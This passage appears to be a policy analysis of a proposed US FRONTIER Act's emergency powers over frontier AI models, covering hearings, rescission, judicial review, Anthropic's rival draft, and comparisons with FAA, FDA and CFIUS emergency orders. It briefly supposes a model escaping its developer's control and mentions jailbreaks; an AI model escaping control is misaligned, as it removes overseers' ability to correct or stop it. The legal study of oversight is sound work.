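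A company can apply for an expedited hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order. The Secretary must hold the hearing and rule within 30 days of the application. The company gets to see everything the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the same phrase as the standard for suspending a company from government work, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If a court adopted that definition, the Secretary could win a hearing without showing that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous.

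The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after ruling on the company's application or after the ten days have passed without one. A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but every renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The company can also apply at any time to have the order lifted in whole or in part (rescission). The Secretary must answer within 14 days, and must lift the order once the company has met the order's conditions or the risk has passed.

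| Step | Who decides | Standard and burden |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | Secretary | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Hearing | Secretary, who may appoint a hearing officer | The Secretary must show adequate evidence |
| Final order or renewal | Secretary | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| Rescission | Secretary | The order's conditions are met or the risk has passed; the bill assigns no burden |
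| Court review of a final order | District Court for the District of Columbia | The company must show that the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful |
| Appeal | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | The losing side must file within 30 days of the judgment |
| Civil enforcement | District Court for the District of Columbia | The Attorney General must show a violation, or that one is about to happen |

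### What a company gains by asking early

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. It lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the Secretary rules on the hearing, whichever comes first. In the table, the Secretary uses all the time available.

| | Company asks for a hearing on March 1 | Company asks on March 11 | Company never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary's ruling due | March 31 (day 30) | April 10 (day 40) | No ruling |
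| Earliest possible final order | Day of the ruling | Day of the ruling | March 12 (day 11) |
| Provisional order lapses | April 7 (day 37) | April 15 (day 45) | April 15 (day 45) |
| End of a final order issued on that last day | July 6 (day 127) | July 14 (day 135) | July 14 (day 135) |

A company that asks at once gains up to eight days. By April 7, the Secretary must either issue a final order, which the company can challenge in court, or let the model go back into use. If the model brings in $20 million a day, eight days are worth $160 million. The gain shrinks by a day for each day the company waits, and is gone by March 9.

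A company that skipped the hearing would give up its right to see the evidence, and it would reach court with a record that the government alone had written. It might get to court sooner, because the Secretary could then issue a final order as early as March 12, but the Secretary could also wait until April 15.

If the company can fix the problem quickly, applying for rescission is better than going through the hearing. An application on March 1 would get an answer by March 15, two weeks before the latest date for a ruling on the hearing. The company should still wait until the fix works before applying, because after one refusal the Secretary can summarily reject another application that contains no substantially new facts.

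Rescission would also give structure to negotiations like the one Anthropic chose over a lawsuit in June, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes. Section 8 would at least give a negotiating company written conditions to meet and a date by which it would get an answer.

Once the Secretary issues a final order, the company can sue. The district court must expedite the case and set a schedule within ten days, but it has no deadline for ruling. A company that sued on April 15 would have a schedule by April 25 and might still be waiting for a ruling when the order expired in July. If the Secretary renewed the order, the company could challenge the renewal too.

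### The Secretary's hearing and the closed courts

The Secretary would issue the order, choose the hearing officer and make the final ruling. Section 8 does not prevent the Secretary from choosing a hearing officer who helped prepare the order. The bill also does not require the hearing officer to be an administrative law judge, a type of agency official whom federal law protects from some kinds of pressure.

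The hearing would still be useful, because the government would have to disclose its evidence and the company could correct obvious mistakes, such as a test of the wrong version of a model. But a Secretary who has just told Congress that a catastrophe is imminent will be reluctant to say a month later that it was not. A hearing officer from outside the Commerce Department would be more likely to find a mistake, and would cost very little.

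More seriously, no court may review a provisional order until a final order exists, and there will be no final order if the Secretary rescinds the provisional one or lets it lapse. A Secretary could therefore halt a model for 45 days on weak evidence, withdraw the order on the last day, and never have to defend it to a judge. At $20 million a day, that would cost the company $900 million. The June halt lasted eighteen days, so under this procedure it could have begun and ended without judicial review.

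The summary of the bill from Rep. Trahan's office mentions court review in the District of Columbia but not the bar on reviewing provisional orders.

The bill makes an exception for constitutional claims, so a company could go to court at once to argue that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. But the exception does not clearly cover a company that accepts the law and objects to how the Secretary used it, such as one that thinks it is being punished for criticizing the government.

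This is a realistic worry. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism during contract negotiations and was not based on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims, so a judge might hear a retaliation case anyway. Congress could settle this by extending the exception to claims about a particular order.

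Even after a final order, the company would face a difficult case. Under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, a judge would decide whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and reasonably explained the decision, not whether the model is dangerous. Courts tend to be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions at the edge of current knowledge, and a prediction about what a frontier model might do fits that description.

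A company might do better to argue about the law than the science. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently what the bill's vague word "imminent" requires, and could set aside an order based on a distant danger.

The company would also have trouble getting the order paused while the case continued. A lawsuit does not pause it automatically. Judges can usually pause an agency's action early if the challenger is likely to win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. Under section 8, however, a judge may pause a final order only after determining that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, which is the question the case itself has to settle. Read literally, this rules out an early pause. The sponsors may not have intended this, and they could fix it by adding the words "or is likely to be".

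### Repeat orders, altered models and fines

When a provisional order lapses, the Secretary can issue another one restricting substantially the same activity only if the facts are materially different. This is a good rule against stalling, but it may be weaker for AI models than for most products. Anthropic says narrow jailbreaks exist for every model on the market, so a Secretary could treat each new jailbreak as a new fact and issue one 45-day order after another. Each order would still need a determination of imminent catastrophic risk, but a judge might never review any of them.

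Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order suspending a model would also cover every version that someone makes by changing the model's weights, for example through fine-tuning or by merging it with another model. It would extend to any later model that learned in substantial part from the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal workings.

Without this rule, a company could make a trivial change, give the model a new name and release it the next day. But the rule also covers models modified to make them safer. If the company retrains the model to refuse dangerous requests, it cannot release the new version until the Secretary lifts or narrows the order. If the order also suspends development, the company might not even be allowed to do the retraining. An order should therefore always permit safety work, but the bill does not require this.

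Extending the order to later models could also be expensive. Developers often train new models partly on the outputs of older ones. A company whose best model was under a 90-day order might have to keep a successor off the market or rebuild it without those outputs, even if the successor did not share the flaw. The company could ask the Secretary for an exemption, but it would bear the burden of the delay.

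The order would not bind an independent rival that had trained its own model on the suspended model's outputs, even though the rival's model might have the same dangerous abilities. The Secretary would have to issue the rival a separate order, and could do so only if its model counted as a frontier model.

Ignoring the order is not a sensible option, even for a developer whose daily revenue exceeds the maximum daily fine of $10 million. The Attorney General could get an injunction without proving irreparable harm, which a plaintiff normally must do, and anyone who willfully violated the order could face prison. The company could not defend itself by showing that a final order was wrong, because the court may not reconsider the order's validity in an enforcement case.

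### Closing off other federal powers

No one in the federal government, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under Section 8. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model if the risk is a substantial part of the reason for it. Any such action taken outside Section 8 would be unenforceable, and the company could sue to stop it.

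As a result, the bill gives companies faster access to a court when officials break the rules than when officials follow them but have the facts wrong. A company could ask a judge for help the same day officials sent it an export-control letter on these grounds, but it might have to wait 45 days if they followed the proper procedure and issued a provisional order.

The clause would not cover everything officials might do to a company they disliked. For example, it would probably not cover a measure like the Pentagon's supply-chain action against Anthropic. A president might also argue that Congress cannot restrict the commander in chief's power to respond to an attack.

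If a company asks for a hearing and the Secretary has not ruled by day 45, the provisional order lapses. The Secretary then cannot issue a final order, because no provisional order is in force, or a second provisional order, because the facts are the same. No other agency may act on the same ground. The government therefore could not lawfully hold back the model on that ground until new facts appeared, even if everyone agreed that it was dangerous.

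The Secretary should face some pressure to meet deadlines, since otherwise the 45-day limit would have little effect. But the public should not bear the risk of a missed deadline. A judge could be allowed to extend a provisional order once, for about a week, if the government showed that the danger remained.

### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to go to the same court, the District Court for the District of Columbia, before a suspension rather than after it. The judge could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, points out that the leaked 37-page text never names Anthropic and is unfinished, with some time limits and penalties bracketed or blank. But The News International reports that Anthropic confirmed circulating a draft, and the company's head of federal affairs,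 Anthony Cimino, has since defended the text.

The process could begin with an outside evaluator's warning to the department. Tech Times UK notes that evaluators have 72 hours from the end of an assessment to report an imminent risk, so an evaluator that spotted a danger halfway through could lawfully say nothing until it had finished. Congress should start the 72 hours when the evaluator first has good reason to believe there is a danger.

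The department would then petition the court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer, users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A sensible judge would surely consider it anyway, because the government's whole case would be about that harm. Adding one sentence that tells the judge to consider it would still help, because the developer's lawyers will cite a list that includes only the considerations on their side.

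| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can first suspend a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge |
| When a judge sees the evidence | After a final order, up to 45 days later | Before any suspension |
| Deference to the government | Considerable on facts | None |
| First period of suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| Other federal powers | Barred for imminent catastrophic risk | Disputed |

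The draft's effect on other federal powers is disputed. As reported, the draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model. But *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino as writing that it "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". If Cimino is right, the draft would not prevent another letter like the one in June, and officials who expected to lose in court could use export controls instead. If the reported wording means what it appears to, Hashim has a point that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic should state in the draft which powers other agencies would keep.

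The draft surprised people partly because Anthropic had published a framework in which it asked for government power over risky releases (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Hashim thinks the company is protecting itself after being the target of a capricious administration. That is probably part of the explanation, but a company that has been through a sudden shutdown may also have useful knowledge of how officials can misuse the power. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told lawmakers it will rewrite the draft's section on state laws. On suspensions, Cimino has said only that the company is open to further discussion.

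The idea has some support beyond Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz, who has been negotiating the Senate's draft, has said he prefers "independent judges".

### Should the order or the judge come first?

The best argument for letting the Secretary act first is speed. A model that has escaped its developer's control could do enormous damage in a day, and an order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. Mowshowitz argues that frontier AI needs a "take it down first" rule because some mistakes could be permanent. Cimino compares the draft to existing procedures for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replies that those are ordinary dangers, and that under the workplace law the government can get a temporary court order without first telling the employer.

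That reply helps Anthropic's side a little, because it shows that a judge can be fast. Judges sometimes issue temporary orders within hours, but a judge who must decide every question without deference and weigh several kinds of harm will need longer.

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a suspension costs a developer $20 million a day, one order in ten is a mistake, and a judge always rules correctly, in three days. If the Secretary acts first, a mistaken order lasts 45 days. If the judge decides first, a dangerous model stays in use for three extra days. The table gives the average cost per case.

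| System | Danger costs $10 million a day | Danger costs $100 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary acts, no judge for 45 days | $90 million | $90 million |
| Judge decides first, in three days | $27 million | $270 million |
| Secretary acts, judge decides within seven days | $14 million | $14 million |

A 1% daily chance of a $1 billion disaster, roughly the smallest the bills count as catastrophic, amounts to an expected loss of $10 million a day. At that level, asking a judge first costs much less than waiting 45 days for one. Asking first costs much more if the disaster is equally likely but ten times as large. The two systems cost the same when the expected loss is about $33 million a day.

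The result also depends on how much one trusts the Secretary. If half of all orders were mistakes, the first system would cost $450 million per case, and asking a judge first would do better in both columns. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act's approach tend to worry about a very bad model, while supporters of Anthropic's tend to worry about a very bad official, though the two groups may agree on almost everything else.

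If the Secretary could act first and a judge had to decide within a week, the government could stop a model as quickly as under the FRONTIER Act, and a mistaken order would last only a few days. Mowshowitz also favors a formal power to take down a model, which the developer could quickly challenge in court. The government would have to prepare its evidence faster, but a department that has just declared an emergency should already have some.

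Secrecy is a weaker reason for keeping judges out. A petition might describe a working jailbreak or reveal what an intelligence agency knows, but judges can seal files and read classified evidence in private. The district court in Washington does this regularly, which is a good reason to send every case there. The FRONTIER Act, however, entitles the company to all the information the Secretary relied on, with no exception for classified material and no provision for lawyers who lack a clearance. The Secretary might then rely on weaker evidence that was safe to disclose, or lose a hearing that the government should have won.

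Too much secrecy also makes people suspicious. After the June halt, Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, and suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and how to fix it. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, so a customer who lost access to a model for six weeks might never get an official explanation. A short public notice naming the model and the general type of risk would give an attacker little help.

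The Commerce Department has a technical advantage over the courts, because it can call on CAISI's testers and most judges have never evaluated a model. But section 8 makes little use of that advantage. The Secretary is a politician who can overrule the Under Secretary and issue a provisional order without any test results. A judge would at least hear experts on both sides question each other's work, and could appoint another expert.

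Judges, like everyone else, would still find it hard to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Anthropic's draft requires them to decide without any deference, which prevents them from using useful knowledge. A judge should be able to give more weight to a careful government test than to a developer's assurance, especially because, as Mowshowitz points out, an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information inside the company.

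Published criteria would help here more than a different standard of review. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Commerce Department publish criteria for restricting a model already in use, and that Congress then write them into law. A judge could then check an order against criteria for which capabilities matter and how severe a flaw must be to justify a restriction. Without them, the judge has to either trust the Secretary or work out a standard from scratch.

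The risk of abuse is the best reason to involve a judge early. An official who can remove a company's main product for 45 days has enormous power over that company, and the Pentagon case shows that the concern is real. But judges who defer to the government on national security might approve most of what the Secretary asked for, whichever system Congress chose. Appeals under the FRONTIER Act would go to the D.C. Circuit. In October, Anthropic asked that court to reconsider a split decision that let the Pentagon exclude its models, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

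Officials could also abuse the power by threatening to use it, which particularly worries Mowshowitz, who wants the government to be able to act first. A Secretary could privately tell a company that an order was coming unless it delayed a model or dropped a public criticism. The threat would be more effective under the FRONTIER Act, because the company would know that it could lose 45 days of revenue before a judge heard its side. An early hearing would weaken such threats, since an official with poor evidence would expect to lose within a week. But it would not help a company that gave in quietly, because there would be no order for a judge to review.

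## How well do appeals work at older safety regulators, and who may bring them?

Older safety regulators often act first and hold a hearing afterwards, and courts have mostly accepted this when the danger is urgent. Appeals are fastest where Congress set a deadline in days in the statute, but a fast appeal is of little use if the reviewer has to accept the agency's facts without checking them. These appeals are also mostly open to those challenging a restriction, not to those who want one imposed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could contest an order blocking its model, but someone who objected to the government's decision not to block a model would have almost no way to get that decision reviewed.

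| System | Who can act at once | Who hears the challenge | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation certificates | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | 5 days on the emergency, 60 days on the appeal | No success for the first 24 applicants |
| Approved drugs | The health secretary, in person | The secretary's own department | "Expedited", with no number of days | Apparently one use, in 1977 |
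| Foreign investment | The president | Courts, on procedure only | None | One company won access to evidence after 21 months |

### Emergency orders in aviation

The FAA can suspend or revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately if it decides there is a safety emergency. Under the U.S. Code (2020), the holder then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB, a separate agency that investigates crashes, to review whether there is an emergency. The NTSB must answer within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the holder can keep flying during the main appeal. That appeal is about whether the FAA was right to act at all. The holder has 10 days to file it, according to the NTSB, which must then decide it within 60 days.

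The 48 hours and the five days add up to a week. If the Secretary of Commerce can act first, an AI developer should have to wait about that long for a judge. So the timetable is realistic, at least for cases as simple as most pilots' cases.

Congress added the five-day review in April 2000, after a long dispute between the FAA and the airshow pilot Bob Hoover. In the first six months, none of the 24 applicants got an order put on hold, and AVweb, an aviation news site, called success "all but impossible". One reason was that the judge had to assume the FAA's factual allegations were true and could decide only whether they would amount to an emergency. The sample is small and old, and the FAA may have saved its emergency orders for people who deserved them. Still, a review that takes the agency's allegations as true is unlikely to catch many mistakes.

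The main appeal is more thorough, but it can take several stages. Melissa Andrzejewski, a 22-year-old commercial pilot, lost her license under an emergency order without a hearing. As Judge Bea recounted, an administrative law judge heard the evidence and ruled for her, but the NTSB reversed that ruling, and she had to go to a federal appeals court.

An AI law should copy the deadlines but not the assumption that the agency's account of the facts is correct. In June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, so a reviewer who had to accept the department's account would have had nothing to decide. War on the Rocks blames the June episode on the lack of "any trusted, standardized process to evaluate the claim". A separate board could provide one, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the board would be independent only of the Commerce Department, whereas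 a court would also be independent of the president.

### The drug power that hardly anyone uses

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to offer a manufacturer a hearing before it withdraws approval of a drug. The drug law, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), makes an exception for an "imminent hazard to the public health". The health secretary can then suspend approval at once, but must promptly tell the company and offer an expedited hearing. The secretary cannot delegate this power, even to the head of the FDA.

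Secretaries appear to have used this power only once, against the diabetes drug phenformin. On April 22, 1977, the Health Research Group, a consumer organization, petitioned for a suspension, according to the court's opinion in *Forsham v. Califano*. Secretary Joseph Califano granted it that summer. Quimbee's *Forsham v. Califano*, a summary of the case, lists his reasons: other countries had banned the drug, several diabetes clinics had stopped using it, the FDA wanted it withdrawn, and studies suggested that it could be causing several deaths a month.

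The plaintiffs in *Forsham v. Califano* (Judge Corcoran, 1977) were seven doctors who prescribed phenformin and six patients who took it, not the manufacturer. They argued that Califano had exceeded his authority and denied them due process, and they lost. The court did not accept that "imminent" had to mean a sudden crisis, which is relevant to the FRONTIER Act because it uses the same word.

Califano's decision also gave later officials a benchmark. In the 1980s another secretary, Margaret Heckler, declined to call two arthritis drugs imminent hazards. According to the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*, she found that the risk from two blood disorders linked to one of the drugs was below the range Califano had found unacceptable for phenformin, an estimated 60 to 1,000 deaths per million users.

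Such orders are rare mainly because drug companies usually withdraw a product when the FDA asks firmly enough, though requiring the secretary's personal decision probably also helps prevent abuse. AI companies may well do the same, as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-5.6, in which case the formal appeal would hardly ever be used. The first AI order will set the standard for later ones, so the Secretary should publish the estimated risk behind it, however rough, and not just the conclusion. Estimating that risk will be harder than it was for phenformin, because an AI model has no death rate to look up.

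### What Ralls won

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. In 2012 the Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon. CFIUS ordered a halt to construction, and on September 28 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Neither CFIUS nor the president gave Ralls the evidence. On July 15, 2014, the D.C. Circuit held that withholding the evidence was unconstitutional, the first ruling of its kind, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014).

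The government had to tell Ralls what it was doing, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but it could keep classified evidence secret. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out that Ralls could not dispute the president's conclusion that the purchase was a threat. Ralls won these rights after 21 months in which it could not build, and it still did not get its wind farms back.

Two other parts of the ruling matter more for AI, because the FRONTIER Act would send its appeals to the same court:

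- Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit heard the due process claim anyway, as Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explains. A developer could use this to get around the FRONTIER Act's ban on reviewing provisional orders. It might not succeed, because the Act's ban is more explicit and the developer could go to court later.
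- The president's order had replaced the CFIUS orders, so a lower court had dismissed the claims about them as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. The D.C. Circuit revived them, because such orders never last long enough for a court to review them, according to Jones Day's *DC Circuit Holds That CFIUS Must Provide Due Process* (2014). A 45-day provisional order would raise the same problem.

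Anyone who challenges a short order risks having the case become moot. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023) recounts how this issue arose in a long-running case about files for 3D-printed guns. A federal judge held a hearing on an injunction in May 2021, and the government then argued that the case was moot because the State Department no longer regulated those exports. An AI statute could let a company challenge an order even after it lapses.

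*Ralls* also suggests a way to add an exception for classified evidence, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. Congress could guarantee developers the unclassified evidence and a summary of the rest, and let the judge read the classified originals.

### When a hearing can wait

The Fifth Amendment says that the federal government may not take anyone's property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped, the Supreme Court set out what to weigh in deciding how much process is due:

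- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely a mistake is, and how far more procedure would reduce that chance
- what the government is trying to protect, and what more procedure would cost it

An order against a frontier model scores high on all of these. The company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars, nobody can measure catastrophic risk well, and the government may be trying to prevent mass deaths. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to let the government act first if the danger is truly urgent. They cite a 1908 case in which the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled food before the owner had a hearing. Without that urgency, they think a company would be entitled to a hearing before it lost a license. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants strict limits on AI, but this reading of the cases is fairly conventional.

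The law is less clear about how long the company can be made to wait afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of a bank president who might have waited up to 90 days for a decision. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer a ruling within 40 days, and the shorter wait favors the Act. But a grand jury had already indicted the banker, so someone independent had looked at the evidence, and a provisional order requires no such check. The order would be easier to defend if a licensed outside evaluator had first found an imminent risk.

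Due process also protects only what a person already has. According to JD Supra, Ralls had a strong claim partly because it had bought the wind farms before the government stepped in. By the same logic, Anthropic's claim over Fable 5, which was already on sale, would be stronger than a developer's claim over an unreleased model. Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify exactly when a developer becomes entitled to release a model, and to make any license expire unless renewed.

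### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a license before publishing the source code of his encryption program. The panel distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only machines read. The full court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent.

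Mark and Scher put model weights on the machine's side of that line. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but that weights differ because nobody discusses a trillion parameters one at a time. They think it also protects text that a person produces with a model's help. A developer could answer that producing text is all a language model does, so shutting it down silences its users.

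If a court agreed with the developer, the government could still require a license, but only with safeguards the Supreme Court has developed in cases about film censorship and parade permits. The law must provide clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The FRONTIER Act does not fully meet some of these requirements. A court could not review the facts behind a provisional order for up to 45 days, and the burden would shift to the company once the case reached court.

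The speech argument would probably not defeat a well-drafted emergency power. Courts have repeatedly upheld limits on software because of what it does, even when it also expresses something, and in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court allowed a restriction on speech to prevent terrorism without proof that an attack was coming. But nobody can be sure how judges would treat a chatbot. Early access to a court would protect the company and help the law survive a legal challenge.

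### What agencies can do with old laws

Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges have decided for themselves what a statute means. The Commerce Department's June directive shows why this matters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the directive cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to every foreign national. For foreigners inside the United States, it also depended on treating access to a chatbot as a "release" of the underlying technology. The essay calls this "a considerable stretch", because users never see the weights and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

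Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the department. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, he called its legal authority plausible, though he found the facts unclear. Before 2024, a plausible reading of the law might have been enough for the government to win, but a judge would now decide which reading is better.

A related doctrine requires Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to licensing AI models, and conclude that no existing agency has that power. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is explicit enough to satisfy the doctrine. The doctrine is a bigger problem for any regulations the Under Secretary might use to fill gaps in the bill, such as the missing penalty for inadequate precautions, so Congress should write that penalty itself.

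### Who can object when a model goes ahead

Customers can object to a block. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington to overturn the directive. It said the shutdown had done its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide. Still, Legion could point to a loss of its own, as the doctors and patients could in the phenformin case.

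People who want a model blocked have a much harder task. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the FDA to stop states from executing people with drugs approved only for medical uses, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, unless Congress has given them a standard to apply. The FRONTIER Act gives courts no such standard, because it provides only that the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order. A court could still enforce the Act's mandatory duties, such as writing regulations within 180 days, but that would not block a model.

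A challenger also needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the court could remedy. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that doctors opposed to abortion could not challenge the FDA's decisions to relax its rules on the drug mifepristone, because they neither prescribed nor used it. Catastrophic risks are hard to fit to this test because each person's share of the risk can be tiny. If a model had a 1% chance of killing 1,000 Americans, each American's risk of dying would be about 1 in 34 million. The D.C. Circuit once accepted a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer as enough for standing, but that risk is 170 times larger.

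Sometimes there is no formal decision to challenge. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" to release GPT-5.6 widely. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as de facto government approval and warns that officials could secretly favor one company over another. The public record does not show what the government found or why it was satisfied.

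The table shows what the FRONTIER Act would offer each kind of challenger.

| Who | If the Secretary blocks a model | If the Secretary does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A hearing, then a court after a final order | No need to appeal |
| Customer | Probably a court after a final order, with no right to a hearing | Nothing |
| State attorney general | Nothing specific | Can sue a developer that breaks its other duties |
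| Licensed outside evaluator | Nothing | Must report an imminent risk, and may refer violations |
| Employee or member of the public | Nothing | Can report an incident in confidence |

State attorneys general have the most useful power here, though it is indirect. They could not ask for an emergency order, and suing the Secretary for doing too little looks unpromising, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that states lacked standing to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. But the U.S. House bill would require large developers to follow their own published risk frameworks, and would let participating states ask a court to enforce that duty. If a framework ruled out releasing a model that could help make a pathogen, and the developer released one anyway, a state could seek an injunction that would in effect withdraw it.

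A state's power to sue has limits. A developer could avoid a lawsuit by writing its framework as vaguely as the federal minimum rules allowed. The state would also have to stop its case if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, so the federal government could end a serious state lawsuit by suing and then settling on terms that favor the developer.

Outside evaluators would have a duty to warn the Secretary but no right to a reply. If an evaluator reports an imminent catastrophe, the Secretary only has to consider issuing an order, whereas a developer that asks for an order to be lifted must get a written decision within 14 days. Congress would receive reports on every order, but the bill does not require the Secretary to report warnings that led to no order. The bill also does not cover disagreements among an evaluator's staff. The lead assessor signs the report, and a colleague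 who thinks it too lenient has no formal way to object.

The bill gives whistleblowers even less. An employee could use the confidential incident-reporting channel, but the Under Secretary must review only developers' reports and "may" review those from the public. The definition of an incident mostly covers things that have already gone wrong, so the channel suits someone who has seen a loss of control better than someone worried about next week's release. The bill does not protect employees from being fired for reporting. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers, and a federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, would do so nationally.

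### The case against letting the public appeal

The best argument against public appeals is delay. A frontier model may be out of date in six months, so a lawsuit that holds it back for that long amounts to a ban, even if the developer wins. In environmental law, many projects have waited years for a court to uphold the agency's review. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting, studied appeals court cases about federal environmental reviews from 2013 to 2022. The cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the review came out, and the government won about 80% of them.

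Companies could also use appeals to hurt competitors. The FDA lets anyone file a citizen petition, which is how the Health Research Group got phenformin suspended. Brand-name drug makers later began filing petitions against cheaper generic versions just before approval. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found that the FDA denied 92% of one class of these petitions between 2011 and 2015. An AI company whose rival is about to release a better model would have at least as much reason to file a petition, and could pay an advocacy group to do it.

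Supporters of public appeals reply that if only developers can sue, officials will learn that they risk a lawsuit only when they block a model. This argument has some merit, but officials also know the public will blame them after a disaster, which pushes them towards blocking. It is unclear which pressure is stronger. A better argument for public appeals is that the government may be wrong or too close to a company, and that an evaluator or a state may have evidence that officials have ignored.

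A right to a written reply would deal with most of that and be much less burdensome than a right to sue. Licensed evaluators and state attorneys general could petition the Secretary for an emergency order, and the Secretary would have to reply in writing within 14 days, the same deadline developers face. The model could stay in use in the meantime, so a competitor would gain little by arranging a petition. If the reply was late, a court could order the Secretary to provide it, but could not decide whether the model was safe. Congress would receive every petition and every refusal, with a classified annex if necessary. Members of the public could send their evidence to a state attorney general, who would have to decide whether it justified a petition.

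## How could it work with allied institutes from the start?

The institute could share test methods and run joint tests with allies from its first day, because CAISI has done both without a statute. Exchanging confidential results is harder, since a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. Congress could solve much of that with a short clause. Letting a test in one country count in another would probably take years. Even the closest partnership is not very secure. In September 2026 the White House asked two American developers to keep new models from British testers, and reportedly dropped the request a few weeks later.

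### Ten members and three joint tests

The institute network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator, after a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego in December 2025.

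The new name describes the work fairly well, because members mostly share what they have learned about testing models. In July 2026 they completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers choosing tests, making results comparable, and getting a model to show its full abilities. The guidance builds partly on a NIST publication, according to a post by the British AI Security Institute, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). American methods therefore already have some influence abroad, which is much of what CAISI wants from the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists CAISI's aims there as practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

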